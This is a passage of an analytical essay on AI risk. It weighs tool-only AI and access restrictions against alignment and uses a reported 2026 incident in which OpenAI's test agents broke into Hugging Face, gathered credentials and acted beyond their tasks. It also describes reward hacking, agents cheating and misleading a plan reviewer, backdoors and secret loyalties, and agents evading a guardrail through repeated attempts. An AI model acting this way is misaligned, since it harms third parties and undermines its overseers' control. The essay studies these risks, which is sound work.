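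The containment explanation also leaves out why the agents tried to get out. A route planner would not try to leave a badly secured computer, but OpenAI's agents looked for a way out because training had made them very persistent and had sometimes rewarded cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises an October report in Fortune, describes two findings that support this. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent which could not solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, so it had no reason not to try cheating. In a separate experiment, Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for taking known shortcuts. The model became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one hacking exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to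 get the answers.

That experiment is the best evidence here that a model can pursue unintended goals, because Anthropic deliberately changed the rewards and the model's behaviour then changed in situations it had not been trained on. This is close to goal misgeneralisation, since the model learned to get good marks when the developers wanted it to solve the problems.

The events of July also offer some support for instrumental convergence. The agents collected credentials, computing power and access, which are useful for almost any goal. OpenAI says that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and pursued whatever might help the group. But METR also found agents that volunteered to help the others by running experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, which an agent maximising only its own score wouldn't do. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised communication grew out of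 training in which it had taught agents to work together. If so, the agents behaved much as the objection about habits predicts. That objection may be right about how these systems work and still not be very reassuring, since hundreds of the agents joined a serious attack.

It is less clear whether such behaviour becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. OpenAI reports that cheating has become more complex as models have improved, and that some agents took greater risks when they spent more effort on reasoning. In Anthropic's three cases, only the newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real, which suggests the opposite, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. A more capable model may be better at recognising a limit and also better at getting past it, so its developers can't rely on the first ability to make up for the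 second.

Better containment and better alignment would both have helped, and OpenAI is working on both. For the claim that restricting access can substitute for alignment, it matters more that tighter control over who had access would have done nothing, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI are about as trusted as operators get. Their trusted status even made things worse, because they were allowed to run models with fewer safeguards than the public gets.

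A defender of the claim can fairly answer that all these systems were agents, and that the mistake was using agents instead of tools. A person who had to approve each command would probably have refused to attack Hugging Face. But testers have to run a model as an agent to find out what it will do as one, so as long as anybody plans to use agents, somebody trustworthy has to run them first.

### From a break-in to extinction

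The damage in these cases was compromised servers, stolen credentials and exposed data, which is far less severe than human extinction. People could still stop the agents. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and METR quotes some that found their credentials had stopped working and decided to wait. Others turned to OpenAI's network, where they remained active until OpenAI began to shut down the tests on 19 July.

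The incidents also don't give us a value for $m$. The tests were unusual, the operators had removed safeguards, and none of the models was known to be capable of killing everyone. So although Anthropic found no catastrophe in 141,006 runs, we can infer almost nothing from this about a model that could cause one. METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

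Well-informed people draw very different conclusions from the same events. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. The article notes that this is his personal estimate and that measuring failures like July's doesn't give a rate for future catastrophes. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

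Seeing whether agents keep power after it stops helping with their task would tell us more directly about the risk of extinction. An agent with a limited goal should give up that power, while one with an open-ended goal should keep it and seek more. What happened in July can't settle this, because most of the tasks the agents discussed were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents still believed they had not passed.

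## Does solving alignment make misuse by those with access worse?

If OpenAI's agents had done exactly what its researchers wanted in July 2026, they would not have broken into Hugging Face. But such agents would also have attacked Hugging Face for any researcher who asked. An AI that obeys reliably is more useful to an operator with bad intentions. Solving alignment therefore makes premise 3 of the substitution claim, that the people who keep access won't misuse it, more important. The same point counts against the reverse claim, that solving alignment would make restricting access unnecessary.

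### The dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present misalignment and misuse as a dilemma, building on a 2023 article by the philosopher Simon Friederich. They assume an AGI capable enough to overpower humanity. A misaligned AGI may take control for its own ends, because power helps with almost any goal, while an aligned one gives whoever it obeys the ability to overpower everyone else. Friederich argues for the second risk almost by definition, since a completely aligned AGI "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is".

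The operators could take control without force, either secretly or by manipulating a population into accepting them as its leaders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it's plausible that no human can be trusted with that much power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that this kind of misuse depends on alignment, because nobody can carry out a long plan with an AI that pursues different goals. A would-be dictator has to win over officers, silence opponents and take control of the broadcasters, in the right order and over many months. The argument is good for seizing power but weaker for destruction, because a poisoner needs only one correct recipe and may not care what the AI does afterwards. They accept that a partly aligned AI might be enough for a single catastrophic act.

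A tool can be useful to a malicious person without being aligned, because that person needs only accurate answers. Building tools instead of agents therefore doesn't remove the risk of misuse by people with access.

Whether better alignment makes the world safer overall depends on how dangerous each outcome is. Let $q$ be the chance that developers succeed in aligning a powerful AI, $T$ the chance of a catastrophe if they fail, and $M$ the chance of one if they succeed. Then

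$$P = (1-q)\,T + q\,M$$

Raising $q$ lowers the total risk whenever $M$ is smaller than $T$. In an invented example where $T$ is 20 per cent and $M$ is 10 per cent, raising $q$ from 50 to 90 per cent cuts the total from 15 to 11 per cent. If $M$ is 30 per cent instead, the same increase in $q$ raises the total from 25 to 29 per cent.

The result changes if only extinction counts. A dictator needs subjects, so most people who want power want others to survive. Suppose half of the catastrophes from misaligned AI kill everyone, but only one in fifty catastrophes from misuse does. Even with $M$ at 30 per cent, raising $q$ from 50 to 90 per cent then cuts the risk of extinction from 5.3 per cent to 1.5 per cent. By that standard alignment is well worth having, although a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be a terrible outcome too.

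The formula also leaves out how long each danger lasts. The danger of misalignment falls sharply once people know how to align powerful AI and everyone who builds it does so, but the danger of misuse continues as long as somebody controls such an AI. Even if the first operators are scrupulous, they will retire or lose elections, and some may change their minds. If failing to align the AI carries a one-off risk of 20 per cent, and an aligned AI carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophic misuse each year, the accumulated risk of misuse passes 20 per cent after 23 years.

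### Aligned with whom, how far and for how long?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the dilemma can be avoided, because some kinds of alignment are less useful to a tyrant than others. The difference would matter if, for example, a would-be tyrant became president of a country where an AI does much of the government's work.

If an AI is aligned to the president alone and he asks it to jail the organisers of a protest, it will jail them. More generally, an AI aligned to some group $A$ gives no weight to the wishes of people outside $A$, so nothing limits how badly it may treat them. The wider the group, the fewer people are exposed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that if $A$ includes every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is outside it. An AI with that target would consider the organisers' wish to stay out of prison and might well refuse the president's order.

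But an AI that takes everyone's interests into account can still fail to protect some people. If it adds up everyone's wishes, it might jail fifty organisers to please fifty million of the president's supporters. "What everyone wants" may also not be well defined. Suppose three equally large groups of citizens disagree about three budgets. One group ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the last Z, X, Y. Two-thirds of the citizens then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X, so whichever budget the AI picks, a majority would rather have a different one. Whoever has to write a rule for such cases has some of the power that the broad target was supposed to spread. People find it easier to agree that an AI must not help to kill or unlawfully imprison anyone, so a broad target probably works better as a set of limits than as a complete guide to governing.

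Alignment also comes in degrees. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that developers might align an AI enough to stop it from taking over, but not enough to make it useful to people who want to take over themselves. The president's AI might always let people switch it off and never seek more power, yet follow complicated orders too unreliably to run a secret police force. Partial alignment could also bring both dangers if the AI obeyed him well enough to design a pathogen but still pursued its own goals afterwards. Companies would find it hard to keep building the first, safer kind of AI, because customers pay for one that follows complicated orders well.

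The risk of misuse also depends on whether an AI's goals change with its target's. An AI is statically aligned if its goals match its target's now, even if the target later wants something else. It is dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching the target's as they change. Suppose a president wants fair elections when he takes office, but three years later he expects to lose and wants to cancel the vote. An AI statically aligned with him when he took office would still have fair elections as its goal, whereas a dynamically aligned one would help him cancel the vote. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that dynamic alignment allows more misuse, and more sophisticated misuse.

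But static alignment preserves mistakes as well as good intentions. If the president learns that the voting machines are faulty and wants to use paper ballots, the AI might resist the change because it still has the goals he gave it. As his wishes and its goals diverge, the AI becomes misaligned, and the danger of a takeover returns. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals after building it. A corrigible AI would accept the paper ballots, but anyone who gained the authority to correct it could also give it a new purpose.

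### Which training methods raise the risk?

In principle, developers could make an AI less likely to take over without making it easier to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that current methods do this. They consider two groups who might misuse an AI. Users can only send it requests, or sometimes retrain it through an interface the developer provides. Developers can change the model itself, and so can anyone who steals or downloads the weights.

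Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument about users concerns the methods that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless using methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, in which a language model takes over much of the rating and judges answers against written principles. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to malicious users as well as legitimate ones. Harmlessness training counteracts this, but users can often get around it, for instance by making a request in which being helpful conflicts with being harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model with little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even if nobody had trained it to refuse.

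Training models to be helpful probably does increase the risk of misuse, but it doesn't follow that alignment research is to blame. Companies train models to be helpful because customers won't pay for a raw text predictor, which may answer a question with another question. If all research on preventing an AI takeover stopped, assistants would still get more helpful, and less of the work would go into making them refuse harmful requests. The risk should therefore be compared with that of the AI companies would otherwise sell, which realistically wouldn't be a raw text predictor.

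The argument about developers is more worrying. In representation engineering, researchers train a separate program to recognise what a network's internal activity represents, then alter that activity to change the network's behaviour. This can make a model more honest or less honest. Retraining can also improve a model's behaviour or worsen it, and can easily strip out its refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the inventors of constitutional AI admitting that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

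Once researchers publish a method for making AI do what its developers want, a dictatorship's engineers can use it on a stolen model or on one they trained themselves. A government could also coerce honest developers into using it. A broad alignment target protects people only until someone with the weights retrains the model to serve a narrower one.

Nobody has measured how much any of this raises the risk of catastrophe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined only a few techniques and call their conclusion necessarily speculative. They think research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, may avoid much of the tradeoff. Robustness makes a model harder to trick without giving anybody a new way to choose its goals. But if developers had chosen those goals badly, a perfectly robust model would also be harder to redirect.

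### A tool cannot object

An agent may be harder to misuse than a tool. A superhuman agent with the goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed most of the time, for the same reason that people would struggle to control it if it had bad goals. A tool has no goals, so it would not resist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore suspect that less agency means less risk from misalignment but more from misuse.

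The proposal to substitute restricted tool AI for alignment relies on tools to remove the danger of misalignment, but it then has to deal with more misuse. A filter that blocks dangerous requests may stop customers, but the person who runs the server can switch it off.

An agent that objects isn't an easy solution either, because it would have to decide for itself which orders count as misuse, and it could be wrong. For example, a military AI might mistake engineers who are retraining it to fix a flaw for conspirators, and resist a change that would have made it safer. Customers also have little reason to buy an assistant that might refuse their requests, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect developers to respond to that preference.

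### Who counts as a bad actor?

Anthropic and OpenAI's 2026 vetting mainly targets misuse by customers. It can't keep out the companies themselves or the US government, which helps Anthropic review applicants for its highest tier.

In a passage of *Superintelligence* that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes, Bostrom warned that even an oracle that works exactly as intended "could give a decisive strategic advantage to its operator", meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world. The operator's power might be illegitimate and might not serve the common good. He also thought that using an oracle could be extremely dangerous for the operator, and that much would depend on who chooses the questions and their order, and on who gets the answers. One remedy he considered was an oracle that refuses to answer if it predicts that its answer would lead to a catastrophe. LawZero's guardrail is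 a recent version of that idea, but an operator could remove it.

Answers alone could help someone take over a country. A defence minister with exclusive access to an oracle could ask which generals are unhappy, what each of them wants, and how the army would communicate if the telephone network failed. Each question looks like ordinary staff work, so a filter that blocks recipes for nerve gas would let them all through.

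People also disagree about what misuse is. A president who postpones an election during a war may believe he is protecting the country. A security service that reads dissidents' messages may have a valid warrant. Screening out people who want to cause harm would not exclude either of them, and in some countries they would run the screening.

The plausibility of premise 3 therefore depends on what it has to rule out. It is fairly easy to believe that a small, carefully vetted group contains nobody who wants to kill everyone, but much harder to believe that no member or successor will ever use the AI to gain or keep power. The substitution claim is about extinction, so strictly speaking it requires only the first of these.

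But an attempt to seize power could still end in extinction, because rivals might start a war to stop it. And a plotter who can't trust many people with his secret has to rely on AI, giving it weapons, passwords and authority with hardly anyone supervising it. If that AI is misaligned, it will already have most of what it needs to take over. In that case the misuse would succeed only because the AI appeared to be aligned.

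### How a small group could seize power

People attempting a coup have usually needed help from others who could refuse. In August 1991, the coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Researchers who study AI-enabled coups worry that AI could make such help unnecessary, and the routes they describe fall into three groups.

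A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, and they would storm the parliament if he ordered it. Whether AI systems make a coup easier or harder depends on what they are aligned to. Systems that serve the leader make a coup much easier than human troops do, but systems that reliably refuse unlawful orders could make one harder, since nobody can bribe them or threaten their families.

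**Secret loyalties.** An executive or engineer at an AI company could train a model to behave normally almost all the time but serve him at critical moments. If the army, the police and the banks all bought that model, he would have a system secretly loyal to him in each. If the company used the model to build its successor, the loyalty might be passed on. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention a related possibility, a backdoor that somebody inserts during training and that the AI itself doesn't know about. Better alignment methods would make a secret loyalty easier to instil, but alignment researchers also develop ways to detect hidden goals.

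**Exclusive access.** A group with much better AI than anyone else for hacking, planning, persuasion or designing weapons could overcome opponents who outnumber it and have the law on their side. Access restrictions can give a group this advantage even when they are meant to prevent misuse. When a company withholds a model from the public because it is too dangerous, its staff and a few approved organisations keep an ability that nobody else has. A developer's staff are also the first to use each new model, and the public may never hear of some models. OpenAI never meant to release the internal model that did most of the hacking in July.

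Building only tool AI would help against the danger of loyal machines. A tool can write the plan for a coup, but people have to carry it out, and a soldier who dislikes the plan can refuse. So premise 3 is easier to defend if premise 4 is true. Exclusive access would still give a group an advantage, but a smaller one, because the group would need people to act on the tool's advice.

### Would wider access keep power in check?

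One response is to give many people access to powerful AI, so that anyone who tries to seize power faces equally well-equipped opponents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recognise this benefit of publishing a model's weights, and add that open models help independent researchers study safety. But they consider publishing weights the form of release most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse, because it gives everyone the fullest access.

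Wide access to AI is a check on power only if people have it independently. A million customers of one company's service can't use it to resist the company, because the company could cut them all off at once. People who have a model's weights don't need anyone's permission to run it, but they still need chips. Publishing the weights therefore doesn't make everyone equal, since a company with a hundred thousand chips can run far more copies of the model than a city council with ten.

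Suppose that $N$ groups independently hold a powerful AI and have similar resources. Each has a chance $b$ of trying to seize power in a given year, and an attempt succeeds with probability $s(N)$. The expected number of successful seizures a year is

$$N \times b \times s(N)$$

Giving more people access also adds people who might try to seize power. Wider access therefore reduces the risk of a takeover only if each attempt's chance of success falls faster than the number of people with access rises. That could well happen, because a would-be dictator has to defeat everyone else with access. But someone who wants to release a pathogen doesn't have to defeat anybody, so the risk of destruction grows roughly in proportion to the number of people with access.

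The table below uses invented numbers. Each holder has a 1 per cent chance a year of trying to seize power. A sole holder's attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time. With $N$ holders, that rate is divided by $N^2$, so it is 0.9 per cent with ten holders. Each holder also has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of deliberately causing mass destruction.

| Independent holders | Yearly risk of a seizure of power | Yearly risk of mass destruction | Total |
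|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.009% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 0.0009% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

On these numbers, ten or a hundred holders are about nine times safer than one or a thousand. The result depends heavily on how quickly the chance of a successful seizure falls as holders are added. If it falls only in proportion to their number, the risk of a seizure stays at 0.9 per cent throughout, and a single holder is safest. Ten holders are no better than one if they conspire, and they aren't much of a check if one of them is a year ahead of the rest. If only extinction counts, the mass destruction column matters far more than the seizure column, which again favours fewer holders.

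The main objection to relying on wide access is that destruction may be easier than defence. A thousand well-meaning groups with excellent AI can try to outvote, outbid or outfight a dictator, but they can't recall a virus after its release. Bostrom's warning that some weapons may have no affordable protection therefore also counts against relying on wide access. The warning matters less for software, where repairs are quicker.

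### Four combinations

The table below covers the four combinations of aligned or unaligned AI and restricted or unrestricted access. "Aligned" here means aligned with whoever operates the AI.

| | Access restricted to a few | Access open to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Those with access use it to take or keep power | Somebody uses it to cause mass destruction |
| Not aligned | It escapes the control of its trusted operators | It escapes control in any of many places, and nobody can recall the copies |

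People who make the substitution claim favour the bottom left cell because they think a tool has no goals and so no reason to escape. People who hope that alignment will make restrictions unnecessary favour the top right one. That hope fails if each copy of the AI serves whoever is running it, because some of those people want to cause mass destruction. It is much more reasonable if every copy refuses to help with serious harm to anyone and nobody can retrain it. Alignment with this broad target would let companies stop vetting users, but they would have to guard the weights and restrict who can change the model, and those restrictions would become more important.

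With only two rows, the table can't show degrees of alignment or the difference between an AI that serves a president and one that serves everyone. Its columns don't distinguish a customer who can only ask questions from an engineer who can retrain the model. The table also leaves out whether the AI is a tool or an agent, which affects how likely the AI is to escape and whether a coup still needs soldiers.

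The table also doesn't show how likely or how bad each danger is. A century-long dictatorship would be a catastrophe, but the people living under it could still overthrow it. A model's place in the table can also change. A restricted model becomes an open one when somebody leaks the weights, and retraining can move a model from one row to the other in an afternoon.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also discuss dangers that involve neither misuse nor an AI's refusal to obey, and these don't fit in any of the four cells. Competing firms and governments might hand one decision after another to AI, because each step saves money and the last to take it would be at a disadvantage. Even if every system did what its operator asked and no operator meant any harm, people could end up depending on institutions they no longer understand well enough to take back.

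## Which strategies combine tools, restrictions and alignment work?

A government or company that doubts one of the four premises can change its strategy. For example, it can outlaw the most dangerous agents instead of assuming that nobody will build them, or restrict access for a few years instead of permanently. Five strategies take this approach, and they leave very different amounts of work for alignment research.

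### Forbidding the most dangerous combination

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes writing a version of premise 4 into law. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks the gravest risks come from systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He considers systems that lack one of the three easier to manage and would regulate them less strictly.

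| System | What it combines | Aguirre's proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Autonomy, and skill at one task | The regulation it already has |
| Personal assistant of limited ability | Autonomy and generality | Lighter liability |
| Passive system that answers questions on any subject | Generality and intelligence | Lighter liability |
| Full AGI | All three | Strict liability, and no licence without safety guarantees |

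Aguirre calls an AI a tool if people can control it, even if it acts by itself, as a self-driving car does. Karnofsky's definition would exclude such a car.

Aguirre's proposal has four parts. Companies would report the computing power behind any model that takes more than $10^{25}$ operations to train or runs at more than $10^{18}$ operations a second. Governments would cap training at $10^{27}$ operations, more than anyone had used when Aguirre wrote, and running speed at $10^{20}$ operations a second. Developers of full AGI would be liable for any harm it did, whether or not they were at fault, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Ordinary liability would apply if a developer showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Regulators would issue licences in tiers, and the top tier would require guarantees before development began.

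Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps through the hardware. A chip with a built-in secret key could sign messages to prove its identity, and the time it takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip could also need a new permit each time it completes a set number of operations, so a regulator could stop a model by withholding the next permit.

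Aguirre admits that a fixed cap on computing power allows more capable models over time. He cites a study in which the computing power needed to recognise images at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improve at the same rate, a cap has to fall by a factor of $2.5^5$, or about 98, over five years to keep the permitted ability constant. The $10^{27}$ cap would then be about $10^{25}$, the level at which he initially asks only for a report. By then the rules would apply to many more computers and owners.

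The strategy also needs premise 2, because people can strip the safeguards from a published model. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, calls for limits on public release like those on the details of nuclear technology. For premise 3, it suggests publicly owned or non-profit developers, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. Aguirre wants developers to demonstrate premise 1. For a system that acts by itself, they would have to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that number, ideally with a mathematical proof. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but nobody can yet do the same for the behaviour of a large neural network.

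The main objection to that requirement is that if a tool is by definition an AI that people can control, "build only tools" means "build only safe AI", and somebody still has to find out how. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the same institute and made a similar proposal in 2024, defines tools the same way. He replies that companies should bear the burden of proof, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do. This is a good answer for a regulator, who can refuse a licence without knowing how to build a safe system. But no powerful system could get a licence without some alignment research.

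A permitted tool may also be easy to turn into a forbidden agent. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't be made autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do. Tegmark would also ban assistants so unrestricted that they would help a user build something dangerous.

Tegmark was arguing against people who want democracies to win a race to AGI and then use it to keep authoritarian states in check. He answers that even those who consider a permanent dictatorship more likely than extinction have no reason to build something they can't control. He argues that both sides could keep improving their tools, and nuclear weapons would still deter each from trying to conquer the other. This is persuasive if AGI is uncontrollable. It will be less persuasive to a government that thinks it has a fair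 chance of controlling AGI, and governments tend to be optimistic about their own projects.

### A predictor that vets agents

Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI, their design for a predictor without goals, as a guardrail in case bans fail and companies build powerful agents. It would check every action an agent proposes by working out the plausible readings of a safety rule, then estimating the probability that the action breaks at least one of them. If that probability is too high, the guardrail would block the action.

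Suppose a hospital's agent tries to move medical records to a cheaper server, and the rule is to avoid harming patients. The predictor assigns a 90 per cent probability that "harm" means only physical injury, and 10 per cent that it also includes a leak of private information. The move has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing injury and a 50 per cent chance of causing a leak. Averaged over the two readings, the chance of breaking the rule is about 5 per cent. But the chance of breaking at least one reading is at least 50 per cent, so a guardrail with a 10 per cent limit on that chance stops the move, whichever reading the agent uses.

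The guardrail should also reject questions that rest on a nearly impossible assumption. The probability of $A$ given $B$ is $P(A \text{ and } B)/P(B)$. If $B$ is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so no answer is more correct than another. A clever agent might exploit this in how it phrases its proposals.

This strategy requires premise 1 to be true of the predictor. It also requires premises 2 and 3, because anyone who controls the software can remove the guardrail, but it doesn't require premise 4. Alignment researchers would still have to make the predictor honest.

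An agent that wants to get past the guardrail can keep trying. If the guardrail misses one dangerous action in a thousand, and the misses are independent, an agent that proposes a thousand dangerous actions has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Operators could shut the agent down after the first blocked attempt, which would leave it about one chance in a thousand of succeeding. But they would also shut down many harmless agents by mistake, and an agent that knew the rule would wait for a proposal it expected to pass. Bengio and colleagues say that more research is needed to determine whether the guardrail could guarantee safety, especially with an agent that hides its goals. They suspect that stronger guarantees would require building the agent itself from Scientist AI.

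The greater obstacle may be the expense or lost performance that comes with making a system safe, which Dung and Mai (2025) call the safety tax. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, they judged seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Scientist AI did well. They thought it would still work under four of the conditions, including an AI's tendency to fake good behaviour, and were unsure about two: whether agency might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and whether a predictor might collude with the agent it was checking. It failed on the safety tax. They expect systems trained this way to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason to use something else.

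Dung and Mai answer that a publicly funded project wouldn't face the same competition. Public money could pay for the predictor. It wouldn't make companies install one that slowed their agents down, but a law might. Bengio and colleagues also suggest adapting today's language models as guardrails in the meantime, which would be cheaper but would again raise the problem of whether the guardrail can be trusted.

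### Deterring states and denying AI to rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) focuses mostly on the governments that might race to build AI, rather than on the design of AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a state sees a rival about to dominate the world with AI, it will sabotage the rival's project. It might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centres. If each side expects this from the other, neither gains by trying to dominate. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

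Such threats don't deter a cult with nothing to lose, so the strategy also includes non-proliferation. Governments would track AI chips much as they track the material for nuclear bombs, and developers would guard their models' weights and keep the models from helping terrorists. The rest of the plan is to stay competitive, for instance by making more chips at home.

Premise 2 therefore has to hold against rogue actors, but not against the great powers. The strategy relies partly on fear instead of premise 3, since a government that distrusts its rival's leaders can still count on them wanting to keep their data centres. The strategy doesn't stop a government from misusing AI against its own citizens. It also doesn't forbid agents in general, so each state would have to align the ones it used.

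The usual objection is that nobody knows how far a rival's AI project must advance before a state should sabotage it. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but AI improves gradually, and a developer might make the decisive advance with better algorithms in data centres it already had. A state might act too late to prevent the advance, or act by mistake and risk starting a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang respond that the great powers already have the means and motive for sabotage, so some deterrence of this kind exists whether or not anyone wants it. They propose making it more stable by distinguishing acceptable projects from threatening ones, moving large data centres away from cities and agreeing on inspections.

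Their reply is convincing about the present but less so about a crisis, which a misaligned agent could start by itself. If relations were tense and one country's agents broke into a data centre in another, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victims would have good reason to suspect the rival government. Deterrence between states therefore works better if each state's agents do what it intends.

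### Holding AI at tool level for a few years

When Karnofsky defended tool AI in 2012, he hoped that a powerful tool would help people work out how to make an agent safe. That suggests a temporary strategy in which developers build AI that can reason about alignment, keep it from acting on its own, use its advice to solve the problem, and only then build agents. All four premises would have to hold, but only until alignment was solved.

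A short restriction needs fewer parties to agree because most of the world can't break it in time. As the earlier formula for training costs implies, a group with budget $B$ can afford a model that costs $C$ today within $T$ years if

$$B \ge \frac{C}{k^{T}}$$

where $k$ is the factor by which the cost falls each year. Take a model that costs a billion dollars, with $k = 3$. A two-year hold needs the cooperation of everyone who could spend about $111 million, which means a limited number of companies and governments. A ten-year hold needs the cooperation of everyone with $17,000.

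The cost may not fall that steadily for a decade, and in practice followers have caught up faster than the formula predicts. The holders of dangerous weights would also have to keep them safe however short the hold was, though a shorter hold makes a leak less likely. On the earlier invented figures, the chance of avoiding a leak is 90 per cent over two years and 37 per cent over twenty.

Holding AI at tool level resembles a pause in development. Both allow more time for alignment work, but that time is wasted if nobody uses it well, and many developers will be ready to move ahead at once when either one ends. The hold costs companies less, because they can go on selling and improving tools. But it is harder to police, because a scaffold that turns a permitted model into an agent is harder to spot than a huge training run. If tools keep improving during the hold, the agents that people build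 from them afterwards will be more powerful than the ones they could have built at the start.

### Can AI do the alignment research?

The plan depends on how well AI can help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its research fellows, tested whether agents running Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten known faults in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip and share the result with the others.

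Each fault had three to five benchmarks. If a model's score on benchmark $b$ was $s_b^0$ before training and $s_b$ afterwards, with 1 as a perfect score, the share of the gap that the method closed was

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}$$

A model that went from 40 to 70 per cent had closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so they couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. A method that closed 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero, although its ordinary average would be 40 per cent.

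For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked in models up to 4.7 times larger, and they did better than no training in nearly all of the conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the faults, and gave each person up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, as the researchers acknowledge. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which must have been lucky. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

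In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

These results are impressive for a task that is easy to score. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had benchmarks, and they warn that their findings may not carry over to research that people find hard to judge. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks. The faults that matter most for extinction risk may be ones that nobody has a benchmark for, such as a goal that affects a model's behavior only once the model is powerful. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and others, who warn that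 on such problems an automated researcher's errors could pass unnoticed because the people checking its work would make mistakes too.

The researchers were also agents, so the study is evidence for Karnofsky's plan only if a tool could have done the same work. I suspect a tool could have done much of it, though more slowly.

About 150 attempts in 48 hours is one every 19 minutes, so a team working in shifts could read each proposal and start the training run themselves. They would have had reason to read carefully, because Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans.

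Aguirre thinks a chain of AIs that each align the next can't work at all. He imagines a first-grader who looks after a fern because its fronds are pleasant. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who does the same for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every step may seem to go well, but the company will end up serving the fern only as much as its managers happen to care about ferns. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 doesn't refute him, since it was a single step between models of nearly equal ability. But people, unlike the fern, can test the model at each step. How much that helps depends again on whether the tests measure the right things.

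Bengio and colleagues would instead have Scientist AI, a predictor without goals, do the research. An agent with its own goals might put a back door that nobody could find in the code it recommends for its successor, but the predictor lacks goals that would lead it to do this. They would first ask it whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible. This proposal is the closest match to what Karnofsky had in mind, but it can't be tried until someone builds the predictor.

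### The calls to slow down in 2026

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, because some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment takes a long time. One response is to slow progress in those other abilities. Anthropic's chief executive called for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was no longer enough by itself.

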